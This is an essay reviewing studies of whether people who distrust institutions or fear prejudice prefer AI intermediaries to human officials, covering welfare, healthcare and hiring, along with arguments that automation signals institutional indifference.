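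People favor the machine more when they have prejudice in mind, and the shift is largest among those with the most to fear from prejudice. But Black participants still ended up roughly indifferent between the two hospitals. The text they were given also did not mention that algorithms can be biased, although Bigman and colleagues cite algorithms for selecting patients for special treatment that systematically under-diagnosed Black people.

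Bigman and colleagues suggest that emphasising inequality could make people more willing to accept AI in healthcare, and propose that it does so by weakening doctors' authority in their eyes. A hospital that took this advice would win support for its algorithm by giving patients reasons to distrust its doctors.

### Officials who share one's background

An institution could also send an official whom people do not expect to be prejudiced. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) included this option in a conjoint experiment with 970 Americans.

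In a conjoint experiment, people choose between made-up profiles with randomly assigned features. Here, each profile described a reviewer who would check welfare applications for eligibility and completeness. The reviewer was either a government employee or an algorithm, and had less than one year, one to four years, or five to six years of training. Government employees also had a race (Black, white or Hispanic) and a gender. Each participant chose one reviewer from each of three pairs.

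Someone who passes over a white woman with little training for an algorithm with a lot may be reacting to her race, her gender, her lack of training or the fact that she is human, so a single choice reveals little about their reasons. But the computer assigns training at random, so well-trained reviewers are on average like the others in every other respect. Researchers can therefore attribute any difference in how often people chose reviewers with more and less training to training alone. They can do the same for the other features. The method also makes it easier for people to act on a reviewer's race, because they could always have had another reason for their choice.

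The table shows how much more likely people were to choose an official than an algorithm. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Who was choosing | Official's lead, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.3 | 5 to 15 |
| White respondents | 11.6 | 5 to 18 |
| Black respondents | 16.6 | 6 to 27 |
| Black respondents, when the official was Black | 30.1 | 2 to 58 |
| Black respondents, when the official was of another race | 10.5 | −10 to 31 |

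Black respondents preferred Black officials to algorithms, but had no clear preference between algorithms and officials of another race. Gaozhao and colleagues had expected them to favour the algorithm in that second case. The result rests on only 103 pairs, so it is compatible with a large lead for the official or a modest one for the algorithm. It does make it unlikely that Black respondents strongly preferred the algorithm as a way of avoiding officials of other races. (White respondents did not favour officials of their own race.)

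Participants also rated the reviewers, and on the whole they thought officials were more likely than algorithms to apply equity and just as likely to apply rules consistently to different people. These participants did not share the expectation behind the substitution argument, that a machine will treat people more alike than an official would.

They cared a good deal about competence. They were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer with five to six years of training than one with less than a year, a difference nearly three times the gap between officials and algorithms. An office whose claimants have a low opinion of its staff might therefore gain more from training the staff than from replacing them with algorithms.

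The reviewers had a low-stakes job, and Gaozhao and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the welfare office. Distrust may matter more in policing. In Miller and Keiser's experiment on red-light cameras, Black respondents favoured automation over police officers, but white respondents did not.

### Choosing an algorithm when nobody can discriminate

If people choose machines because they expect them to be impartial, fewer should choose them when a human has no opportunity to discriminate. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested this with real money, mostly on students recruited through the University of Hamburg.

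Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros in a grid and from solving a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. They then saw what a partner had earned, and chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between the two of them. The person was a stranger with nothing to gain. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey, so if 76% of them had left a split alone, the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same.

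At the start, everyone had also chosen which of two paintings they preferred. Psychologists use trivial choices like this to create groups, because people may favour those who chose as they did. In one version of the experiment, nobody learned what anyone else had chosen. In the other, the human decision-maker and both partners knew each other's choices, so the decision-maker could favour the partner who shared their taste.

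The threat of discrimination made little difference to how often participants chose the algorithm. They chose it 63.25% of the time when the paintings were secret and 63.89% when they were not. Those who had reason to fear discrimination against themselves chose it 64.63% of the time. Participants had noticed the threat, since those who knew about the paintings rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point less fair on a seven-point scale.

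Most of these choices must therefore have had another motive. The human decision-maker was anonymous, so people were not avoiding an unpleasant encounter either. They may have preferred the combined judgment of several hundred people to that of one stranger, although their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Taste in paintings is a weak stand-in for race because people don't inherit family stories of mistreatment by those who prefer a different painting. The experiment shows that people can want an algorithm without fearing prejudice, but it provides little evidence about those who have good reason to fear it.

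After accounting for how the money was divided, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to their ratings. They disliked inconsistency most. Whoever made the decision, they rated it more than a point less fair if it mixed principles, for example by rewarding talent but not effort. The algorithm mixed principles in 13% of its decisions and the humans in 3%, so here the algorithm was less consistent, even though consistency is supposed to make machines attractive.

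### Distrust of people in general

In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) asked people directly how much they distrust others, and studied their views of content moderation, the screening of social media posts. They showed 676 Americans a post with or without a flag for hate speech or suicidal thoughts, and told them that an AI, a human or both had made the decision, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*.

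People who tended to distrust others put more trust in the AI. Molina and Sundar think these people were applying a "positive machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. Experienced technology users trusted the AI less because they believed machines miss the nuances of language.

Conservatives were also more likely to trust AI moderation, which Molina and Sundar suggest may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. If so, that trust is odd, because the social media companies also run the AI.

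In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) use the term "deferred trust" for when people turn to AI because they distrust humans. They described 30 situations to 55 Colombian students and asked whom they would turn to for guidance: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. In three situations where the chatbot was popular, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

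The evidence for this link is weak. The models the researchers used to predict which students had chosen the chatbot scored between 0.54 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students also favoured the chatbot mainly for factual questions. One of the 30 situations involved finding out when the light bulb was invented, which a student could ask a chatbot without distrusting priests.

Unlike Lee and Rich's experiment on skin-cancer diagnosis, neither of these experiments measured distrust of an institution. Someone can be suspicious of people in general without having an opinion about the benefit office, or trust their neighbours and still expect the office to cheat them.

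### When people know what the machine learned from

People who expect prejudice from officials may also know that developers often train AI systems on officials' past decisions. If caseworkers have investigated Black claimants more often than others, a model trained on their files may learn to do the same, and replacing the caseworkers would then not remove the effects of their prejudice.

A participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black users of AI writing tools, made a similar point. If the people who train these systems are biased, the participant said, their bias will end up in the system, which might reject someone without a "white sounding name". *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which Black Americans tended to be more concerned than white Americans that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks.

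In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) tested what happens when people learn that an algorithm is biased. They asked a nationally representative sample of US parents how schools should share out scarce tutoring. Overall, parents thought a predictive algorithm was fairer than a school counsellor's judgment, requests from parents, fixed rules or a lottery.

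Parents of lower socioeconomic status favoured the personal knowledge of counsellors and parents, while better-off parents preferred the algorithm. Parents' race made no consistent difference to how they compared algorithms with counsellors. These findings don't fit the substitution argument, because earlier research had found that schools respond more to advantaged white parents, so one might expect other parents to prefer an algorithm.

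Johnson and Zhang then told parents about a bias in the algorithm against disadvantaged students. Most of those who had rated it fairer turned against it. Low-income and less-educated parents, whose children the bias would hurt, opposed it most. In Bigman and colleagues' experiment, Black participants' preferences similarly shifted away from the doctor after they read about bias among doctors. People seem to turn against whichever decision-maker they have just heard is biased against them, so one news story about a biased algorithm could undo their preference for the machine.

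Some people may not insist on the same rule for everyone. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that people of all political leanings and racial and gender identities approved of fair algorithms and condemned ones that favoured historically privileged groups. But for bail decisions, members of racial minorities viewed "affirmative" algorithms, which give priority to disadvantaged groups, as favourably as fair ones.

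### Marginalised groups disagree about AI

The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 742 people in which attitudes to AI varied among marginalised groups. Black participants viewed AI more favourably than white participants. Transgender, nonbinary and disabled participants viewed it less favourably than others did, and nonbinary people had the most negative views. Among disabled people, those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions were particularly negative. The survey therefore did not find the greater enthusiasm for AI across marginalised groups that we might expect if distrust of officials led people to prefer machines.

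*From tools to thieves* (2025), which asked Americans for metaphors describing AI, found that non-white participants, especially Black participants, trusted it more than white participants did. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), 33.3% of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of non-LGBTQ+ respondents. The study had only 60 LGBTQ+ respondents, but the gap is large.

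Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, argues that AI systems sort people into rigid categories, which is a problem for those whose identities do not fit them. These people may fear a machine because it applies one rule to everyone. This fear is a form of uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's case. For example, a trans claimant whose documents show two different names might do better with a caseworker who listens to the explanation than with a system that reports a mismatch.

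Haimson suggests that Black participants' favourable views may reflect "a pragmatic or hopeful openness" to what technology could do, rather than show that AI is working well for Black communities. The survey asked about AI in general, including whether people expected to use it and whether it would improve their lives. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want a Black caseworker to check their welfare application, as Black respondents did in Gaozhao and colleagues' experiment.

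### Preferring the machine without trusting the office

If someone expects prejudice from an official but none from a machine, the substitution argument gives them a good reason to prefer the machine to that official, but no reason to think better of the office.

A machine can compare better with a human official when people trust the government less. In an online experiment with 318 Chinese citizens, *Trusting Humans or Bots?* found that people saw more risk in dealing with a government chatbot than with a human official. But trust in government reduced the perceived risk of dealing with the official more than it did for the chatbot. If that trust fell, the official would therefore seem riskier by a larger amount, and the chatbot would look better by comparison even if no one had come to trust it more.

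The office that hires the official also chooses the machine. Someone who distrusts one caseworker may believe that the office has installed an impartial system, but someone who thinks the whole office is against them has little reason to believe it. So the argument is most persuasive to people who trust the organisation more than its staff. In American health care, the surveys suggest that people more often feel the opposite, trusting their doctors but having little confidence in the medical system.

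## When automation is taken as a sign that the institution does not care

A claimant can believe that a machine is fairer than a caseworker and still resent the office for switching to one. The caseworker may have been prejudiced, but the office was at least paying someone to deal with the claim. The pessimistic view of AI intermediaries is that people notice when an institution stops spending its staff's time on them and conclude that it does not care what happens to them.

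### Indifference, hostility, error and inefficiency

Institutional indifference is an institution's failure to give weight to how it affects people when it has a commitment to do so. A benefit office that takes no interest in a claimant's broken boiler is not indifferent in this sense, because repairing boilers is not its job.

Suppose instead that the claimant's payment arrives three weeks late. The cause is hostility if a caseworker who dislikes the claimant delayed the claim, error if someone mistyped an account number, and inefficiency if five people had to sign the same form. The cause is indifference if the office knew payments like this one were going out late, could have prevented it, and did not think it worth the trouble.

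A late payment looks the same to the claimant whether the office made an honest mistake, is inefficient, or does not care. The best evidence of indifference is usually how the office responds to a complaint. An office that made an honest mistake will correct it, and an inefficient one will at least try, but an indifferent one will carry on as before. An office that leaves a known error in place for years has become indifferent to the people affected, even if the original mistake was innocent.

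People seem to see less hostility in a machine than in a person. Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were even more forgiving when they learned how the algorithm had picked up its bias from historical data. This makes sense if outrage is a response to ill will, which software does not have. But the lender could have checked the system for bias before using it, and one that did not bother was indifferent. The participants were also observers, and the applicants who lost the loans may be less forgiving.

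### Indifferent people

Offices treated people with indifference long before they had AI. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public and have some discretion in how they do it. Many took the job because they wanted to help, but they have too many cases and too little time, so they sort people into types, fall back on routines and ration their help, for instance by making people wait. Lipsky argues that these shortcuts become the policy the public experiences, whatever lawmakers intended.

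In *The Social Production of Indifference* (1992), which draws heavily on fieldwork in Greece, the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld asked how societies famous for their hospitality could produce such cold officials. He called indifference "the rejection of common humanity" and argued that officials and the public both sustain it. Blaming "the system" lets the official avoid responsibility and gives the citizen an explanation to offer the family after coming home with nothing. An official who blames the computer for refusing a claim is using a newer version of the same excuse.

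The fair comparison for an AI intermediary is therefore the official whom people would otherwise have met. If that official has six minutes per claimant and spends them typing, claimants lose little attention when a chatbot takes over.

### What staff time tells people

The argument that automation looks like indifference goes like this:

1. Staff time is expensive, and institutions are short of it.
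2. By giving some of it to a person, an institution shows that the person matters.
3. A conversation with an AI intermediary costs the institution almost nothing.
4. Replacing staff with AI therefore withdraws a sign that the person matters, even if the service improves.

Economists would call the staff time a signal, an action that is informative because someone insincere would find it too much effort. A handwritten letter of condolence works the same way, even if a printed one would be better written.

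The second premise is too broad. Staff time is a sign of care only if people think the institution is spending it for their benefit. A fraud investigator may spend forty hours on a single claimant, who would much prefer less attention. So the argument applies best to people who expect an institution to neglect them. Those who expect harm may be relieved when it pays them less attention. For example, someone who fears the police is unlikely to mind if an officer no longer visits.

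An institution that automates a service may still care about the people who use it. A clinic that installs a chatbot, for example, might move its receptionists to a desk where they help patients with forms. Patients who don't see the desk have to guess what the clinic did with the time it saved, and those who already distrust the clinic will probably guess that it cut the receptionists' jobs.

Governments have given people reason to see automation as a sign of indifference. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) argues that people often confuse government efficiency with "doing more with less", and gives the 2025 cuts by the US Department of Government Efficiency as an example. An algorithm that ranks people by need can help an office use its resources well. But if the office treats the algorithm as a reason to cut those resources, the ranking can leave stark disparities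 in who gets help. An applicant who sees new software and a smaller budget arrive in the same year can reasonably connect the two.

### The worry that a machine will miss what is particular

Another reason people object to a machine is uniqueness neglect, the concern that it will overlook what is distinctive about them. The idea comes from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, who offered students a free stress assessment. Some students learned that a doctor would do the analysis and others that it would be a computer. Both groups read that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. About 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with about 27% when it was a computer.

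That experiment doesn't explain why people resisted the computer, so Longoni and colleagues ran further experiments that tested factors that should matter if uniqueness neglect was the cause. People who saw themselves as more different from others resisted medical AI more. The resistance went away when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

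Uniqueness neglect is a doubt about the machine's abilities, which is different from thinking the institution does not care. A patient might think a hospital cares a great deal but has bought a tool that cannot handle unusual cases. Better software could remove that doubt, but it would do less for a patient who thinks the hospital bought the tool to avoid seeing them. The two problems can occur together, since a hospital that keeps using a tool it knows mishandles unusual patients is indifferent to those patients.

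The same worry appears in hiring, where *Rejected by an AI?* lists the assumption that AI cannot recognise what is unique about an applicant among the reasons people dislike automated selection. It is less clear how the worry affects people who distrust an institution because of how it treats their group. A Black patient may want a doctor to notice an unusual symptom but not to draw conclusions from the patient's race. If doctors tend to see the group first, the patient has less individual attention to lose when a machine is used instead.

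### A general preference for people

Many surveys find that people prefer human decision-makers. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most involving serious risks. Strong majorities in all six countries preferred humans. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, many British participants preferred caseworkers to AI even when both were equally fast and accurate.

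Poor performance can't be the whole explanation. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, people chose between hypothetical decision-makers whose performance figures came from the same range whether they were human or not. The human was still 7.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen in a crime scenario (1,567 respondents) and 4.3 points more likely in a loan scenario (1,416 respondents). These gaps are real but small, and they could come from the loss of a sign that the institution cares, from uniqueness neglect or from unfamiliarity.

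If people objected to AI mainly because it looked uncaring, we would expect care to feature in how they judge it. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues found some sign of this when they asked who should decide which patients get priority. Four qualities summed up how people saw human staff and autonomous programs: agency, emotional experience, freedom from bias and freedom from error. People evidently consider whether the decision-maker has emotions, even though a program doesn't need them to rank patients by need.

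Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, give less support to the idea that people take automation as a sign that the institution does not care. They had 589 Americans judge 100 uses of AI and found that five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability. None of these is about whether the organisation cares, and care could explain little of the remaining variation, unless people were already counting it under one of the five. Still, someone can find a use of AI acceptable and think a little less of the hospital that adopted it.

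People also dislike some impersonal methods that involve no AI, such as a lottery, which treats everyone alike regardless of their circumstances. *Lottery or Triage?* reports a survey of 15,380 people in 14 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic about how to allocate vaccines among nurses. Half judged a lottery and half judged a committee of expert doctors. Agreement that the lottery was appropriate averaged 37 on a scale from 0 to 100, ranging from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. Average agreement was higher for the committee in every country.

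That result also bears on the idea that people reject algorithms for sharing out scarce resources because they cannot understand them. A lottery is very easy to understand, so being understandable is not enough to make a method popular. Removing personal judgment does not always make a method unpopular, either. The American parents in Johnson and Zhang's experiment rated an algorithm fairer than a counsellor's judgment, and fairer than a lottery by an especially large margin.

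People may want a justification for a decision rather than an account of how the system works. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of Tom, a patient who demands to know why an automated system has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. Software tools can estimate which facts about Tom raised or lowered his ranking, but they rely on a rough approximation of the system built after the decision. Tom is asking for a moral reason for putting other patients first, which these estimates don't provide.

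A hospital could give Tom that reason itself by explaining why it ranks patients by, say, urgency and chance of survival, and then checking that the system ranks them that way. If the hospital only hands him a chart of statistical weights, or its receptionist shrugs, Tom has some grounds for thinking it doesn't care.

### Students interviewed by a bot

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people draw conclusions about an organisation from its use of AI. In the study, 15 students at an American university talked to a voice-only AI interviewer about how they used AI tools. A researcher then asked each student what the interview had been like.

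The students accepted automation for standardised tasks, and one thought it suited interviews where "you have to stick to the script". They were less accepting where they expected some care. Another student said an AI interview suggested "the company didn't have time to sit down", and a third expected it to put people off an employer. The researchers had not mentioned hiring, and they conclude that AI interviewers bring it to mind. But the bot had asked students about AI and jobs, which may have prompted the comparison. The students were also predicting their reaction to an employer, rather than describing one that had treated them this way.

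Fifteen students, nearly all undergraduates, are a weak basis for claims about the public, and the researchers were asking about a system they had built. Zhang and colleagues also think it is arguably unfair to infer indifference from an automated research interview, where less is at stake than in a job interview. But they connect the finding to earlier research on hiring, in which people accepted automated interviews less as the stakes rose. Applicants in that research also judged AI selection less fair, partly because it took away the chance for someone to understand them as a person.

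The bot's manner gave the students another reason to feel ignored. Of its 428 turns, 27% were bare acknowledgments, 7% paraphrased what the student had said, and only 5% asked for more detail. Students found its repeated phrases, such as "wow, that's interesting", hollow, but those who praised its listening pointed to the paraphrases. The bot ran on a voice model from mid-2025. A newer one might well listen more convincingly, but it would not address the complaint that the company had no time to sit down with students.

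People can like a chatbot and still think less of the institution that uses it. Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. One student, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the bot never got confused. Human listeners had made time for this student but were visibly impatient.

### When AI makes officials sound kinder

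AI can also make an institution seem more caring. In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2026) took 20 exchanges from a Chinese website where people write to local officials and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite the officials' replies to be clearer, politer and more empathetic. Then 220 citizens each rated six replies, three of them rewritten, on a five-point scale. In a parallel test, 214 civil servants rated citizens' messages, half of which the AI had made clearer and less angry.

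| Who rated what | Quality rated | Change with AI revision, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, officials' replies | Politeness | +0.34 |
| | Empathy | +0.27 |
| | Contribution to trust in government | +0.27 |
| | Feeling heard | +0.24 |
| | Clarity | +0.11 |
| Civil servants, citizens' messages | Politeness | +0.52 |
| | Respect | +0.39 |
| | Clarity | +0.15 |
| | Urgency | −0.07 (not significant) |
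| | Empathy needed in the reply | −0.11 (not significant) |

These results suggest that AI need not make an office sound cold. If officials with too many cases write curt, muddled replies, as Lipsky's account suggests they will, software can improve those replies and make readers feel more heard.

These findings do less to weaken the argument about staff time, because an official had written every reply and the AI only revised it. The readers did not know about the AI, so as far as they could tell, an official had taken the trouble to be kind, which, according to the argument, is the kind of sign people look for.

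The study also measured trust narrowly. Readers judged how much a single reply to someone else's problem added to their trust in government. A person who has waited four months for an answer to their own problem may care less about the reply's tone. About 73% of the readers were under 36 and 92% lived in cities, and Zhang and Nie did not select them for distrusting the government.

Zhang and Nie did not test the effect of knowing that AI was involved, but research in settings outside government suggests that part of the gain would disappear. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. The researchers varied who wrote the reply and, separately, whom they named as its author. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people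 felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

It is unknown whether the benefit of AI's wording outweighs the harm of the AI label in a letter from a benefit office. The label "an official wrote this with help from AI" may do less harm than "AI wrote this". A warm letter is a sign of care partly because warmth takes effort. In the longer term, once people assume that every office uses software to sound warm, they will learn less from a kind letter, including one that an official wrote unaided.

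Software that makes citizens' complaints politer could also make an office more indifferent without anyone intending it, because officials may use anger and distress to judge which complaints need attention. Zhang and Nie found overall declines in urgency and in the need for empathy, but these were small enough to be due to chance. For complaints alone, they report that the need for empathy fell from 3.50 to 3.24. However, in the same topic-by-topic tests they also report a rise from 3.89 to 3.91 as highly significant, which is hard to believe with a few hundred ratings per topic.

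### Midnight, a blocked call and a rude clerk

A tenant comes home at midnight to an eviction notice. The council's offices are closed, but the tenant learns from its chatbot that they do not have to leave that night and where to get help in the morning. The argument about staff time does not apply here, because no official would have answered at that hour. If anything, the council has spent money on people it used to leave waiting. If it later closes its daytime desk because the chatbot handles the enquiries, the tenant could get the same answers and reasonably take them as a sign of neglect.

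Now suppose that a claimant whose payments have stopped asks a chatbot for a person, and it offers the same four help pages again. The office employs people who could fix the problem and has arranged things so that they never hear about it. If managers can see in the transcripts how many claimants ask for a person and give up, and they change nothing, the claimant is right to call the office indifferent. A two-hour telephone queue does much the same without AI, and Lipsky would have recognised both as rationing. An overstretched office might be trying to keep its staff free for emergencies, but then we would expect the chatbot to put emergencies through. (Whether institutions should guarantee access to a person is a matter of design.)

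The argument that automation shows indifference is hardest to defend when a courteous machine replaces a clerk who sighs at claimants and talks over them. Claimants lose some time with staff, but the clerk used that time to humiliate them. Whether the change shows indifference depends on why managers made it. Managers who acted on complaints about the clerk were taking claimants' feelings into account. If they only wanted to save a salary, the courtesy is a side effect and does not show that they cared.

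Claimants can rarely find out which it was. Some who used to think that the office despised them may decide that it doesn't think about them. They might find the counter easier to face, but they would still distrust the office because they would expect it to ignore their interests.

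## Healthcare: patients who mistrust medicine

Few of the experiments described so far measured whether participants distrusted the institution in question. *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?* (Lee and Rich, 2021) first measured people's medical mistrust, then tested whether those with more of it compared an AI with a doctor differently. Other researchers have since surveyed patients about discrimination and AI, and counted how many people used a health service after it introduced AI.

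### A skin check by a doctor or an AI

Lee and Rich recruited roughly equal numbers of Black and white Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They measured medical mistrust with a 12-item questionnaire, which included an item on whether doctors have the best interests of the participant's ethnic group in mind.

A week later, participants imagined having a skin-cancer screening in which they would upload photos of their skin to a website and get the results by email. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that either a dermatologist or an AI would examine the photos. The two descriptions were otherwise the same, and both mentioned training on a large set of images. After exclusions, 187 people remained, 45% of them Black.

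Black participants averaged 3.93 on the seven-point mistrust scale, and white participants averaged 2.55. Lee and Rich split the sample at the median score, which put most Black participants in the high-mistrust group and most white participants in the low-mistrust group. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, where higher means more trusted or fairer.

| Rating | Physician | AI | Physician's lead |
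|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, low-mistrust group | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| Trust, high-mistrust group | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |
| Fairness, low-mistrust group | 5.99 | 5.18 | 0.81 |
| Fairness, high-mistrust group | 5.17 | 4.81 | 0.36 |

The physician's lead in trust over the AI is 0.45 points smaller in the high-mistrust group. Trust in both is lower there, by 0.77 points for the physician but only 0.32 points for the AI. The difference for the physician is too large to put down to chance, but the difference for the AI could be due to chance, so mistrust of medicine may have little effect on how people see the AI.

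Lee and Rich's "high" mistrust group consists of participants whose mistrust was above the sample's median. On average, this group leaned towards trusting both the physician and the AI, rating each above 4, the middle of the scale. Lee and Rich's conclusion that people who mistrust medical providers see healthcare AI as "equally untrustworthy" is therefore too strong.

### Why the result does not show equal trust

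The study also doesn't show that the high-mistrust group trusted the two "equally." The physician's lead of 0.35 in that group was not statistically significant, which means that a lead of this size could easily turn up by chance even if people trusted both the same. But Lee and Rich's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9 for this lead, which includes both zero and 0.80, the lead in the low-mistrust group. To show that people trust the two about equally, a study would need an interval narrow enough to rule out any meaningful difference.

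Lee and Rich also tested each group separately and found a significant lead in only one. This can happen even when the true lead is the same in both groups. If it were 0.6 in both, a study of this size could easily find 0.80 in one and 0.35 in the other. To find out whether mistrust changes the comparison, researchers need to test whether the two leads differ.

The published figures allow a rough version of that test. The difference between the leads is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors, √(0.16² + 0.16² + 0.19² + 0.21²), or about 0.36, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.2. The result leans towards mistrust narrowing the gap, but is also compatible with no narrowing. Splitting people at the median probably made the experiment less sensitive, because it puts people with nearly identical scores in opposite groups.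 An analysis using everyone's exact score might have given a clearer answer.

The scenario also limits what we can learn from the experiment about encounters with doctors. The dermatologist never meets the patient, so the patient cannot face a dismissive remark or an impatient look. If mistrustful patients would value an AI mainly for sparing them such treatment, the experiment would not detect that benefit.

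### What patients wanted to know about the AI

Lee and Rich then interviewed 21 people, 15 Black and six white. They mainly chose people with high mistrust scores, and 17 of the 21 had medium or high mistrust.

Before seeing any detailed description of the AI, six interviewees (three white and three Black) said that it could not be biased. Half of them also made the substitution argument, saying that doctors were biased against Black people and that AI might avoid the problem.

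Another six interviewees, all Black and with medium or high mistrust, said without prompting that they worried the AI might be biased. One asked what kinds of people the developers had tested it on, pointing out that sensors had often worked poorly on dark skin. So even among Black interviewees who mistrusted doctors, some expected AI to avoid doctors' prejudice, while others expected it to be prejudiced too.

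A Black woman with high mistrust said she had mostly been treated fairly because she lived in a mainly Black community and usually saw Black or minority doctors. An AI that replaced her doctor would take away the part of medicine she trusted.

The interviewers also showed everyone four descriptions of the same AI. The first came from the experiment. The second added figures on the training images and on accuracy compared with dermatologists. The third added a general statement about fairness, and the fourth a specific commitment to eliminate racial, gender and other discrimination. Fifteen of the 21 preferred the fourth, including all four people with low mistrust.

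The most mistrustful interviewees doubted that the commitment was sincere. The man with the highest mistrust score called it "lip service" unless the developers gave the tool to Black people and other people of colour for free, or at least recruited them for clinical trials. Others wanted to know how the developers would carry out their promise, or whether their hiring reflected it. One interviewee had not thought about unfairness until the third description mentioned it, and then became more worried. Patients can prefer one description to the others without believing it, so a hospital that adopted the most popular wording might still fail to convince the patients it most wanted to reach.

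### Discrimination and trust in a hospital's AI

Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, found in a 2023 survey of 2,039 US adults that people who had faced discrimination in healthcare were warier of AI there. This suggests that bad experiences with staff don't drive patients towards machines. Of all respondents, about 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them.

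People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting on both questions. Their odds of trusting the health system to protect them from harm by AI (the number who trusted it divided by the number who did not) were 43% lower than other people's. Those with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of those with low trust. Knowing more about medical AI made no clear difference, so teaching patients about the technology may do little to increase their trust.

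When Nong and Platt controlled for discrimination, general trust and other characteristics, Black respondents were no less trusting than white respondents, and had somewhat higher odds of trusting the system to protect them from harm. This fits the idea that how a health system has treated someone matters more to their trust than their race itself, although a one-time survey cannot establish cause.

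These findings do not contradict Lee and Rich. Nong and Platt asked about trust in the health system's use of AI. People who distrust their hospital may expect it to misuse an AI and still think the AI is no worse than the hospital's doctors.

A later survey, *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,939 US adults to imagine being at risk of type 2 diabetes and rate their comfort with two more specific uses of AI. In one scenario, a doctor used AI to draft a plan for diet and medication and then reviewed it. In the other, the patient used a chatbot with access to their health records. People were slightly more comfortable with the doctor's use of AI (2.49 on a four-point scale) than with the chatbot (2.27).

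Black respondents' odds of being comfortable with the doctor's AI were about half those of white respondents. The two groups did not clearly differ in their comfort with the chatbot. This contrast looks too large to be chance. It suggests that a doctor's involvement reassured white respondents more than Black respondents, as we would expect if some Black respondents had doubts about the doctor. Lee and Rich warned in 2021 that adding a human to an AI system might not reassure Black patients with high mistrust.

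Putting a doctor in charge does reassure the public on average. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 3,000 Americans to choose between two imaginary visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. They cared even more about performance, and were 32.5 points more likely to choose an AI that outperformed specialists than one that did worse than a general practitioner.

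They also preferred an AI trained on data representing the US population to one whose training data was not described. But they did not like an AI trained disproportionately on data from wealthy white men any less than the one with no description. This is surprising given the questions Lee and Rich's mistrustful interviewees asked, though some respondents may care a great deal about this even if the average respondent does not. Most respondents were white, and the main results do not show whether a clinician's presence helped with people who mistrust clinicians.

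Patients might also think less of a doctor who relies on AI. Experiments on this have had inconsistent results, according to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. In some, people trusted a doctor working with AI about as much as one working alone, and in others they saw the one using AI as less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

### A chatbot for therapy referrals

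Patients' behaviour can differ from their survey answers. In England, people with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, usually online. Some local services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. It collects the details the service needs, asks about symptoms, gives somewhat empathetic replies and attaches the answers to the patient's referral record.

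The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* reviews a study of this chatbot that Habicht and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an ordinary online form, over the three months before and after the launch. The data covered 129,400 patients.

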